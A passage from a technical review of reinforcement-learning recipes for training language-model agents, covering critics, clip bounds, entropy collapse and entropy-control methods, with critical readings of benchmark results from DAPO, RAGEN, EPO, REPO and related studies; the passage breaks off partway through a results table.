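Suppose the agent can fix a certain kind of bug 1 per cent of the time. The chance that eight attempts contain no success is 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, and some trainers discard it. Larger groups help slowly:

| Success rate | No success in 8 attempts | In 16 | In 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
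| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

PPO learns little more from these failures. If the critic correctly predicts 0.01 at the start of an attempt and λ = 1, the first token gets an advantage of −0.01 after a failure and +0.99 after a success. If the critic has seen only failures and predicts 0, further failures give PPO no signal. The critic isn't at fault, because 0 is the best prediction its data support.

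Normalising the advantages can turn this lack of signal into noise. Many PPO trainers subtract the mean from the advantages in a batch and divide by their standard deviation. If all attempts fail and the critic's predictions are off by about 0.001, this rescaling enlarges those errors to a typical size of 1, and the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in reward. Qi and colleagues removed the rescaling because of a similar problem when the policy succeeds almost every time.

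When some attempts succeed, a critic can at least keep the penalty for expected failures small. With one success in a group of eight, GRPO gives every token in the seven failures an advantage of −0.38. A critic that predicts 0.01 throughout gives them −0.01. Shen and colleagues observed this effect in a 35-billion-parameter model with rewards of −1 and 1. In failed answers of more than 20,000 tokens, average advantages stayed near zero on hard problems and below −1 on easy ones.

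A critic can also supply a baseline for each task from a single attempt, so a trainer can spread its attempts over more tasks. In the same study, PPO-style training with one attempt per problem averaged 80.9 per cent on seven benchmarks, against 70.4 and 67.4 for two methods without a critic. With eight attempts per problem, it scored 80.5, against 76.4 for a GRPO variant. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the training recipes differed in more than the critic. Shen and colleagues also use the critic's first prediction to select problems before the model attempts them, favouring those with a success rate near one half. This saves computation, but it mostly postpones the hardest problems until the model has improved.

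The critic would be most valuable for giving partial credit within failed attempts. Suppose it has learned from other repositories that opening the faulty file raises the chance of success from 1 to 20 per cent. With λ = 0, the token that completes the command gets an advantage of +0.19 even if the attempt later fails. With λ = 1, it gets −0.01, and the tokens just after it get −0.20. Rewarding progress in a failed attempt therefore requires a λ below 1, but this also lets the critic's errors bias the policy. It is unlikely to help with critics that predict the direction of change about as well as chance. A critic that estimates value once per turn has only 40 steps to evaluate instead of 20,000, which may make the problem easier.

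A critic cannot produce the agent's first success. If the agent never opens the right file, it cannot learn what that file contains from predictions about the files it did open. Training then needs easier tasks, a reward for partial progress, or enough varied attempts for the agent to succeed by chance.

### What a critic costs

Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic at 112 gigabytes, including the optimiser's state. That is 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter critic would need about 512 gigabytes. Each batch also requires one pass through the critic to predict values, and a forward and backward pass to train it. Pretraining the critic adds more computation. *T1* trained its critic for one epoch before updating the policy, and Zhou and colleagues trained theirs for 30 steps.

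Shan and colleagues found that small critics are about as accurate as large ones, which suggests that much of the critic's computation may be unnecessary, but they tested this only on mathematics and with a policy that didn't change. Attempts also take a lot of computation, since each attempt at the bug fix requires 40 turns and a run of the test suite. Qi and colleagues' method made one attempt per problem and matched or beat a method that made 16, but both made the same total number of attempts per iteration. Their method also needed extra computation for the critic, so the comparison doesn't show which method learns more from the same amount of computation.

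## Controlled experiments on single answers: clip bounds and entropy control

To test a clip bound or an entropy bonus, researchers train copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, changing only that setting, and compare the results. They usually report entropy, the average accuracy of a single answer, and pass@k. Average accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions, because average accuracy rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, while pass@k at a large k mostly reflects how many problems it can solve at all. Both matter for a coding agent, since a user normally runs it once per bug, but in training it can learn from a task only if at least one attempt in a group succeeds.

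### DAPO and clip-higher

Clip-higher comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems, making 16 updates per batch. Entropy fell quickly, and in some groups the answers became almost identical.

They blamed the upper clip bound. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before PPO stops rewarding the increase, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the bound. In their runs, the tokens that reached the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. They therefore raised ε_high to 0.28 but left ε_low at 0.2, because a looser lower bound would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero.

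The new limit for the token at 0.01 is 0.0128, which is only slightly higher, but the difference compounds over batches. If the clip were the only constraint, the coding agent from the earlier example would need 19 batches instead of 26 to raise the probability of the right file path from 0.0001 to 0.01. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that clip-higher also lets a token at 0.8 rise to 1 instead of 0.96, which should make the model's outputs less varied. That effect seems minor in practice, since entropy grew uncontrollably in their own clip-higher run.

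DAPO's ablation adds one technique at a time and measures accuracy on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised this to 36, clip-higher to 38, a gradual penalty for overlong answers to 41, and weighting all tokens equally to 42. Discarding groups of answers with equal rewards raised it to 50. The test has only 30 problems, so clip-higher's 2-point gain is less than one problem. VAPO, which has a critic, lost 14 points when its developers removed clip-higher's wider upper bound from the finished recipe. The benefit of clip-higher evidently depends on the rest of the recipe, and neither ablation measures it reliably.

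### Discarding groups with equal rewards

The largest gain in DAPO's ablation came from discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and sampling new problems until the batch is full. All-correct groups give GRPO no signal and become more common as the model improves, which leaves fewer useful groups in each batch and makes the gradient noisier.

The filter's main weakness is that it doesn't help with hard problems. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a trainer using groups of eight still needs roughly 100 attempts to get one usable group. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples more answers for problems that need them, and this can be combined with the filter. The paper also criticises the filter for discarding mostly hard and easy problems, which concentrates training on those of middling difficulty. The filter does skew the batch this way, but the discarded groups provide no training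 signal for GRPO anyway.

Other researchers haven't found the same gain. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO had the same average accuracy, 44.0 per cent, as one trained with clip-higher alone. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The filter added more than 25 per cent to the time per step, and after about step 75 the model did worse with it than without it. Lian suggests that the filter removes correct answers and leaves inferior ones to compare. But DAPO's published method keeps or discards whole groups, so either Lian's implementation differed or something else caused the worse results.

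### PPO with a critic

Most experiments on clipping use GRPO, but three studies also trained PPO with a critic.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, began with a formula for how training on one sampled token k changes entropy. It uses the quantity Q(k) = p(k) · (ln p(k) + H) from the analysis of the clip by Park and colleagues:

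ΔH ≈ −η · ρ · Â · ( Q(k) − Σ p(i) · Q(i) )

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Reinforcing a token lowers entropy if its Q is above the policy's average. Unlike the covariance formula, this needs no advantages for tokens the model didn't sample, so a trainer can compute it during training.

To check the sign of the effect, the researchers trained on only some of the tokens. For correct answers, entropy fell when they kept only tokens with positive Q and rose when they kept only those with negative Q. Both results reversed for wrong answers. This is good causal evidence because the researchers chose which tokens to train on and entropy moved as predicted each time.

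They then built two entropy-aware clips, which drop a token from a wrong answer if its Q is unusually far from average. The batch version compares Q with its average over the batch, and the vocabulary version first subtracts the expected Q at that position. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DAPO500 is 500 problems held out from DAPO's training data.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | DAPO500 |
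|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.15 | 13.75 | 40.98 |
| PPO, batch version | 16.56 | 15.31 | 46.12 |
| PPO, vocabulary version | 17.60 | 15.21 | 44.50 |
| GRPO | 16.88 | 15.42 | 48.03 |
| GRPO, batch version | 19.69 | 16.35 | 49.68 |
| GRPO, vocabulary version | 18.12 | 15.94 | 49.65 |

The gains on DAPO500 are the most reliable because each AIME set has only 30 problems. With PPO, the batch version gained 5.1 points on DAPO500 but still scored below plain GRPO. Low entropy was therefore probably not PPO's main problem in this setting, and a poor critic is an obvious possible cause. The data always came from the current policy, so PPO's ordinary clip never took effect. The experiment therefore tests entropy control and provides no evidence about the best ε.

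Cai and colleagues did compare clip bounds under PPO. They start from an approximation for small changes, in which the KL divergence between the old policy μ and the new one is

KL ≈ ½ · Σ μ(a) · (ρ(a) − 1)²

The same change in ratio therefore adds less divergence when the token is rare. Their method, RIPO, allows every token the same divergence by setting ε = √(δ/μ(a)). With δ = 0.02, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.024, while one with probability 0.8 can rise only to about 0.93. RIPO therefore lets the probabilities of rare tokens change more than PPO does, but less than DPPO, whose equivalent ε grows with 1/μ(a).

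They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. DCPO also adapts its clip bounds to each token. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Model size (parameters) | PPO clip | Clip-higher | DCPO | RIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 58.0 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 79.2 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 81.6 |
| 7 billion | 91.7 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.4 |

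The test set has about 1,000 problems and each model answered each problem once, so at 90 per cent accuracy the standard error of a score is about 1 point. Clip-higher's effect, between −0.9 and +1.7 points, could easily be due to chance. RIPO came first at all four sizes, which is more convincing than any one of its margins. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy fell to near zero with PPO's clip but not with RIPO's. With only two updates per batch, the clip could affect only the second, so a larger effect is possible when trainers reuse each batch for more updates.

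In Lian's experiment, adding an entropy bonus to PPO increased the share of clipped tokens and the distance from the reference model, and consistently lowered accuracy over 520 steps. Lian attributes this to the bonus keeping the model from committing to good actions. The clip may also have contributed, because it limits only the reward term. The bonus can therefore keep moving a token's probability after the token has left the clip range and lost its reward gradient.

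Lian also compared whole algorithms. After training on Countdown, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.4 per cent to 50.3 with PPO, 50.8 with GRPO and 53.3 with DAPO without its filter. DAPO also scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, with 30.0 per cent against 28.2 for GRPO and 27.1 for PPO. These algorithms differ in their clip bounds, KL penalties and averaging of the loss, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of clip-higher. The half-point gap between PPO and GRPO on GSM8K is too small to show whether a critic helps.

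### Clip bounds, data reuse and diversity

*Revisiting Entropy* (Findings of ACL 2026) separates the effects of factors that most studies change together. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, varying the clip bounds, the number of updates per batch and the training data. They sampled 64 answers per test problem. The table gives final entropy in nats and scores in per cent. The first two scores are averages over five sets of mathematics problems. The last is average accuracy on LiveCodeBench programming problems, although the model was trained only on mathematics. Clip bounds are 0.2 unless stated otherwise.

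| Setting | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| 2 updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 | 10.7 |
| 4 updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| 4 updates, ε_high = 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| 4 updates, ε_low = 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 11.4 |
| 4 updates, ε_low = 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 | 8.6 |
| 4 updates, no clip | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 | 9.4 |

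Loosening the upper clip bound raised entropy and loosening the lower bound reduced it, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts. The looser lower bound also gave the worst pass@64 in the table, which supports DAPO's decision to leave that bound unchanged. But tightening the lower bound to 0.12 gave the worst accuracy, so higher entropy did not guarantee a better model.

Entropy was about 0.37 nats before training. With one update per batch, the clip has no effect, yet entropy still fell to 0.118 nats. Training on the reward therefore caused most of the drop, and a symmetric clip lowered entropy further when the trainer reused data. Removing the clip did no visible harm at four updates per batch.

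With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under symmetric bounds and rose faster under clip-higher. Four updates instead of one also increased the reward on training problems, but accuracy on test problems rose by less than 1 point and pass@64 fell by 3, which looks like overfitting. People who train coding agents may face the same problem, because each attempt takes so long to collect that they have a strong incentive to reuse their data.

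To study diversity, the researchers trained on subsets of 616 to 10,001 problems, chosen either at random or from a few clusters of similar problems. Smaller subsets generally led to lower entropy, but they also repeat each problem more often. If these runs lasted 400 steps like the others, the model saw each problem about 166 times in the 616-problem subsets and six times in the full set. Comparing random and clustered subsets of the same size isolates diversity better. The clustered subsets gave lower entropy at four of five sizes, but usually by less than 0.01 nats, so repetition may explain more of the decline than lack of variety does.

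The study also tested the covariance account of entropy collapse. Across five training settings and two versions of the formula, the correlation between the covariance at a step and the fall in entropy at that step was close to zero, and never above 0.05. The researchers suspect the AdamW optimiser, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps. Noise may also contribute, because consecutive batches contain different problems. The account may still be right about the overall trend, even though it predicts changes at individual steps poorly.

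The sign of the advantages had a much clearer effect on entropy. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when the model trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.884 nats when it trained only on tokens with zero or negative ones. Li and colleagues' theorem predicts this difference. Accuracy was poor in both cases, at 42.3 and 42.7 per cent respectively.

A simple control also raises doubts about how Clip-Cov works. The researchers removed the gradients of an equal share of tokens with positive advantages, chosen at random instead of by covariance. Accuracy was 44.9 per cent, compared with 45.0 for Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov had a higher pass@64 (75.8 per cent, compared with 73.1), so choosing tokens by covariance may help preserve variety even if it doesn't improve single answers.

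### An adaptive entropy bonus

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune. In *Revisiting Entropy*, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse, whereas 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that the right coefficient also depends on the training data, so they adjust it automatically. The trainer sets a target entropy and compares it with the current value at every step:

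- If entropy is below the target, it applies the bonus and increases the coefficient for the next step by a fixed amount.
- If entropy is at or above the target, it switches the bonus off and reduces the stored coefficient by the same amount.

They also discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward, because the entropy bonus would act on those groups without a reward signal, which can destabilise training. DAPO discards such groups for a different reason.

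According to He and colleagues, the method kept entropy above the target while test scores improved steadily. Their 32-billion-parameter model's average on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench rose from 57.8 to 72.8 per cent. This gain came from the whole recipe, which also selected data carefully, increased context length in stages and omitted the KL penalty. The researchers made only one update per batch for this model because reusing data sped up entropy collapse and usually hurt test performance. Larger batches and groups had little effect on entropy.

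The 7-billion-parameter experiments in *Revisiting Entropy* test the adaptive bonus more directly. With four updates per batch and a target of 0.2 nats, accuracy was 43.1 per cent, 1.9 points below GRPO without the bonus. With a target of 0.37 nats, it was 45.4 per cent, slightly above GRPO. Pass@64 improved in both cases, to 72.1 and 73.8 per cent. The bonus clearly controls entropy, but its effect on accuracy is small and depends on the target.

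### Should entropy be kept high?

There are reasonable arguments for letting entropy fall. Cui and colleagues found that models gained reward roughly in proportion to the entropy they lost. A deployed agent also usually gets one attempt, so its user cares more about average accuracy than pass@64. In code, a single wrong token can break a program. *Revisiting Entropy* found a correlation of −0.89 between a model's entropy and its average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, where clip-higher scored 5.9 per cent and symmetric bounds scored 12.4 per cent.

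Part of that gap may come from sampling the answers at a temperature of 1, which keeps all the randomness left in the policy. The two settings were much closer on pass@64 for the same programming problems, at 32.4 per cent for clip-higher and 34.6 per cent for symmetric bounds. A lower temperature might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, though the study didn't test this.

A model doesn't have to give up entropy to gain reward. When the adaptive bonus targeted the model's entropy before training, entropy fluctuated around that value while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above plain GRPO's. Wang and colleagues' vocabulary version, which also kept entropy higher, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on DAPO500 from 53.0 to 61.9 per cent and its pass@8 from 84.0 to 86.6.

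The pass@k results do suggest that very low entropy is harmful, at least in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Revisiting Entropy* gives scores for 19 trained versions of this model, not counting the data subsets. Six ended below 0.05 nats, and their pass@64 on mathematics averaged 70.0 per cent, against 73.3 for the other 13. Their average accuracy was only 0.4 points lower. Two of the six had a lower pass@64 than the untrained model, which scored 68.4. Very low entropy also went with overconfidence. GRPO narrowed the gap between the probabilities the model gave to correct and incorrect answers, and rewarding low entropy made this worse.

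More entropy brought no further benefit above 0.05 nats. The five versions that ended above 0.3 nats averaged 73.3 per cent on pass@64, about the same as those that ended between 0.05 and 0.3.

Cai and colleagues' results are less favourable to high entropy. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and measured pass@128, the share of problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts. On AIME 2025, GRPO, whose entropy had fallen almost to zero, scored 53.3 per cent. DAPO, whose entropy kept growing, scored 40.0, and RIPO, which kept entropy at a moderate level, scored 60.0. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, GRPO scored 30.0 per cent, DAPO 26.7 and RIPO 45.3. When the researchers made RIPO's upper limit much looser than its lower one, entropy exploded and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 43.8 to about 28 per cent. The extra randomness evidently produced bad answers more than new ways of solving problems.

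Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't fit the pattern. Going from one update per batch to four reduced its entropy from 0.136 to 0.038 nats, but pass@64 rose from 53.7 to 57.4 per cent. The version with the lowest entropy had the highest pass@64, 58.8 per cent, so a single entropy target is unlikely to suit every model.

On balance, it seems sensible to prevent entropy from collapsing but not to maximise it. The case for preserving some entropy is stronger during training than at deployment, because a developer can make a finished agent less random by lowering its temperature, but can't add strategies the agent never tried in training by changing that setting.

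### Limits of single-answer experiments

The DAPO and Skywork models have 32 billion parameters, the models in the PPO comparisons have at most 14 billion, and Lian's has 1.5 billion. None of the three PPO comparisons reports repeated training runs. Sampling 32 or 64 answers per problem gives a precise score for one trained model but doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Across Park and colleagues' repeated runs without an upper clip, pass@32 on MATH-500 varied by far more than most of the differences between methods here, so single runs with loose bounds and high entropy are especially weak evidence.

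The tasks also lack an environment. A model solving a mathematics problem can often correct an odd choice a few sentences later, but a coding agent's odd choice may delete a file or use up a turn, and the environment's reply then stays in the agent's context. The right amount of entropy could therefore be lower for agents, or it could be higher because they have to search for information. *Revisiting Entropy* reports that limited computing resources restricted its training to mathematics, and it names agents as an untested case.

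Cai and colleagues also ran two tests of Qwen3-8B-Base on tasks somewhat closer to those of agents. RIPO averaged 44.9 per cent on four programming benchmarks, against 39.7 for GRPO, and 43.4 per cent on four sets of search questions, against 37.7. Neither test included clip-higher, so they don't show whether RIPO's more complicated rule is better for these tasks than simply raising the upper bound.

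## Controlled experiments on agents: entropy, exploration and collapse

In a multi-turn task, the agent's early choices determine what it reads later. A policy that becomes too narrow or too random therefore lowers its current score and worsens the data it learns from next. Several groups have tested how clip bounds, entropy control and reward signals affect this problem.

Most of their experiments use four environments. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, where the agent does tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments. WebShop is a simulated shopping site on which the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, and unit tests check the final state. This makes AppWorld the closest of the four to a coding agent's work.

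### The echo trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games. In Bandit, the model chooses between a safe and a risky option; in Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back; and in Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid with holes. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Each batch had 16 attempts at each of eight tasks, with up to five turns per attempt.

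Under both PPO and GRPO, performance on the games usually improved at first and then collapsed. In Bandit, the agent first reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later repeated a fixed template. The researchers call this the "echo trap". Training reinforces a phrasing that happened to earn reward, so the next batch contains more of it, and the alternatives disappear from the data. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent this.

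They then looked for signals that change before the reward does. In PPO's Frozen Lake run, the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not drop until step 90. The size of the gradient spiked late, between steps 90 and 170 depending on the game, and runs were unlikely to recover afterwards. Entropy was harder to interpret. The researchers list a drop in entropy as a symptom of collapse, but it also declined steadily in GRPO's healthy Frozen Lake run, and it rose or moved erratically when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban.

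Falling reward variation is ambiguous too. Bandit's safe option always gives a reward of 0.15, and its risky option gives 1 a quarter of the time. An agent that settles on the safe option has no variation in reward, while one that settles on the risky option, which has the higher average reward, has a standard deviation of 0.43. In PPO's Bandit run, variation was lowest around step 70 and average reward peaked at step 120, possibly because the agent first learned to choose the safe option and then found the better one. Variation also disappears when an agent succeeds every time, so for a bug-fixing agent it is hard to interpret without the success rate.

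### What filtering, the critic and the clip changed

On Bandit and Sokoban, PPO collapsed later than GRPO and reached higher scores, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the critic. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable. Two thirds of moves there slip sideways, so the value of a position is hard to predict. A critic that predicts value once per turn, as in Turn-PPO, might work better there. Both methods did well on WebShop, where the model's rewards were high from the start.

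The stabilised recipe trains only on the tasks whose rewards vary most between attempts. By default it keeps 25 per cent of tasks, or two of the eight in a batch. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75 per cent delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half avoided it. The filtering helped GRPO less.

This filter also changes how often the trainer reuses data. The trainer made one update for every 32 attempts, so a full batch of 128 gave four updates, and a batch filtered to 25 per cent would give one. With a single update, clipping has almost no effect. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that using each batch for five or ten updates slowed learning and hurt performance on other tasks. Some of the filter's benefit may therefore come from less reuse.

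The recipe also dropped the KL penalty and adopted DAPO's clip bounds of 0.2 and 0.28. Each change raised the success rate and lengthened the stable phase. This is encouraging for clip-higher, but the agents were still weak. One trained 0.5-billion-parameter model solved about 21 per cent of tasks in both Sokoban and Frozen Lake.

### Entropy that swings up and down

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EPO*, argue that unstable entropy, more than entropy collapse, is the main problem for agents. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld and a 3-billion-parameter one on ALFWorld, with three random seeds. Tasks could take more than 30 turns, and the only reward came at the end. With PPO on ScienceWorld, entropy swung widely while the reward stagnated. Their explanation is that all turns share the same weights, so an update that makes late turns more random also affects early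 ones in the same way, and no intermediate reward corrects the error.

Their method, entropy-regularised policy optimisation (EPO), adds an entropy bonus and a penalty for straying from past entropy. The paper's formulas mix a loss with a quantity to maximise. With consistent signs, training maximises

J = L_clip + λ · (H − α · β · P)

H is the entropy averaged over the tokens in each turn, then over turns, then over attempts, so a short turn counts as much as a long one. P averages the following penalty in the same way:

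[κ_l · H̄ − h]₊ + [h − κ_r · H̄]₊

Here h is the entropy at one token, H̄ is the mean entropy over all earlier training steps, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The constants κ_l and κ_r set the lower and upper limits of a range around H̄ in which the penalty is zero. The penalty's weight, β, is 1 + e^(−g·k/k_mid), where k is the training step, k_mid is the halfway point and g is a constant. β falls from 2 towards 1 during training.

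The corridor weakens the entropy bonus at tokens that are already too random, but it never pushes their entropy down. A small rise in a token's entropy raises the objective at a rate of λ(1 + αβ) below the corridor, λ inside it and λ(1 − αβ) above it. Xu and colleagues used α = 0.1, so early in training these rates are 1.2λ, λ and 0.8λ.

The corridor also compares each token's entropy with an average. When a coding agent copies a passage, almost every token has much less entropy than average and would get the strongest push towards randomness. A token where the agent chooses between two files would probably be above the corridor and get the weakest push.

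The paper's theory doesn't explain why the method works either. It includes a proof that total deviation in entropy grows only in proportion to the number of turns, but the proof assumes that the policy stays inside the corridor. Without the corridor, the deviation supposedly grows with the square of the number of turns, because each turn adds the same drift. But entropy can't fall below zero or rise above its maximum, so that drift can't continue for long.

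The table gives success rates after convergence, in per cent, on task variants the agent had seen in training and on new ones.

| Method | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38.4 | 39.1 | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| PPO with EPO | 96.8 | 96.2 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| GRPO with EPO | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |

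EPO raised PPO's score on ScienceWorld from 38.4 to 96.8, but plain GRPO reached 81.6, so much of the gain came from repairing a baseline that had failed. EPO hardly helped GRPO there, but on ALFWorld it raised GRPO's score by 12.5 points and PPO's by only 1.1. On the seen ALFWorld tasks, PPO's best score during training, averaged over the seeds, was 85.4 with EPO and 95.8 without it. EPO seems to help most where the baseline does badly, which is consistent with a method that prevents failures more than it raises the best achievable score.

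PPO with the bonus but no corridor levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent on ScienceWorld. That is a large effect for a term that changes the bonus by at most a fifth, so a replication by another group would be useful. Keeping β constant on ALFWorld gave similar final results but slower early progress.

### Giving early turns a larger bonus

Xu and colleagues found that giving early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones did worse than a uniform bonus. The larger early bonus had seemed natural for a bug-fixing agent, which needs variety while it looks for the fault and precision while it edits.

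They give two explanations for the failure, which are not quite consistent. The first is that entropy in both early and late turns barely differed from the uniform version because the turns share parameters. The second is that late-turn entropy fell too quickly and left the agent unable to recover from earlier mistakes. In either case, the extra weight failed to raise entropy in the early turns. Shared parameters can't be the whole reason, since the context shows how far a task has progressed, and a language model's entropy is routinely low in one context and high in another.

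### Numerical precision

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which entropy sometimes collapsed and sometimes grew out of control. Which one happened could depend on how the computer rounded numbers.

Common training libraries round a model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. A token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6, and near that value bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/32, so the measured probability ratio changes in steps of about 3 per cent. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding also biases the ratio upwards on average, so tokens reach the upper clip bound sooner and the lower bound later. According to Park and colleagues' account of clipping, both effects reduce entropy.

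Measurements showed the predicted shift in clipping. The theorem may not explain the whole shift, however, because the average bias for this token is only about 0.01 per cent if the two rounding errors are independent. Petrenko and colleagues kept the outputs in full precision and trained in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, which also reduced the mismatch between the sampling and training engines. With an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, DAPO's entropy had collapsed before these two changes but rose rapidly after them. Some of the entropy collapse in earlier work may therefore have been a rounding artefact.

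### LOOP, REPO and ADAPO

The AppWorld experiments build on LOOP, a 2025 method that had the best previous reinforcement-learning result on that benchmark. LOOP keeps PPO's clip but has no critic. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failing one gets −2/7 = −0.29. Unlike GRPO, LOOP doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO uses the same advantages as LOOP but makes only one update on each fresh batch, so it needs no clip.

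Petrenko and colleagues propose two ways to control entropy. REPO changes the advantage of each token:

A′ = A − b · (ln p + H)

where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. The bracket is negative for unlikely tokens, so a positive b raises their advantages and lowers those of likely ones. One version, REPO-D, is equivalent to an entropy bonus but estimates it from sampled tokens alone, which saves the memory for a whole vocabulary of probabilities.

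The version in the main experiments, REPO-R, sets b = ζ·|A|. For a token with probability 0.01 at a position with 0.4 nats of entropy, the largest allowed ζ, 0.05, raises the advantage from 1 to 1.21 in a successful attempt and from −1 to −0.79 in a failed one. Like other methods that act through the advantages, REPO-R has no effect when all attempts at a task earn the same reward. A controller compares entropy with its level in the first batch, doubling ζ when entropy is too low and halving it when too high. It can also make ζ negative to reduce entropy.

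ADAPO adjusts the clip instead. It keeps the lower bound at 0.2 and starts the upper bound at 0.28. It raises the upper bound by 5 per cent, to at most 0.32, when entropy is below its initial level, and lowers it by 5 per cent, to no less than 0.2, when entropy is above that level.

The agents trained on only 90 AppWorld tasks and were tested on 168 ordinary tasks and 417 harder ones. Entropy fell by nearly 90 per cent under GRPO. LOOP behaved similarly, while entropy fell considerably less under RLOO. Under DAPO, entropy sometimes grew uncontrollably, notably with the 32-billion-parameter model. REPO-R scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO higher than DAPO, with steady entropy.

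But the best AppWorld agent, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO in FP16, used neither method. It solved 79 per cent of the ordinary tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones. Entropy control may therefore mostly correct problems caused by reusing data. It is still useful for coding agents, because training only on fresh data makes the whole system wait for the slowest attempts.

Across checkpoints, test accuracy rose with the agent's total entropy over training. The relationship was stronger on AppWorld than on mathematics. Much of this comparison is between algorithms that also differ in other ways, so it's weak evidence that entropy caused the improvement.

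### Learning a second task

Developers may want to train an agent further on another kind of task. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, then continued training from the best checkpoint on AppWorld. They also trained in the opposite order, with three seeds each. In both orders, the model trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while the models trained with DAPO and especially REPO-R started the second task with more entropy and kept improving.

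This is a good reason to preserve entropy even if doing so doesn't improve performance on the first task. The test doesn't prove that low entropy alone caused GRPO's difficulty, because the models may have differed in other ways after the first stage. Sampling from GRPO's checkpoint at a higher temperature at the start of the second stage would have been a useful control.

### Clip and KL settings with tools

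*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, studies models that call tools while solving problems. The models first learned to use tools from recorded examples. The baseline was GRPO with both clip bounds at 0.2 and a KL penalty. A second recipe raised the upper bound to 0.28 and penalised overlong answers.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the second recipe raised the best accuracy on the AIME competition from 54.7 to 70.9 per cent for the 2024 problems and from 40.9 to 68.1 per cent for the 2025 problems. It also raised both pass@32 and average accuracy. The baseline's entropy collapsed early, whereas the second recipe's rose and then levelled off. The paper attributes the difference to the baseline's tight upper bound and strong KL penalty, but the recipes also use different rewards, so it is unclear from this comparison how much each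 setting contributed.

A separate sweep changed only the upper clipping bound. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the same performance after 60 steps with a bound of 0.315 as it did after 100 steps with 0.28. The stronger 4-billion-parameter model improved faster at first with 0.35 than with 0.28 but finished worse. Weaker models may therefore benefit from a looser clip. This is plausible because they have more to gain from actions they rarely try, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

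The best agents in this study made fewer calls and reasoned at greater length before each one. Over 70 per cent of their calls succeeded. Another experiment found that reasoning before acting can hinder learning.

### Reasoning before acting

*When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) trained agents with and without a reasoning passage before each action. The table gives success rates in per cent.

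| Model and method | ALFWorld, with reasoning | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with reasoning | WebShop, without |
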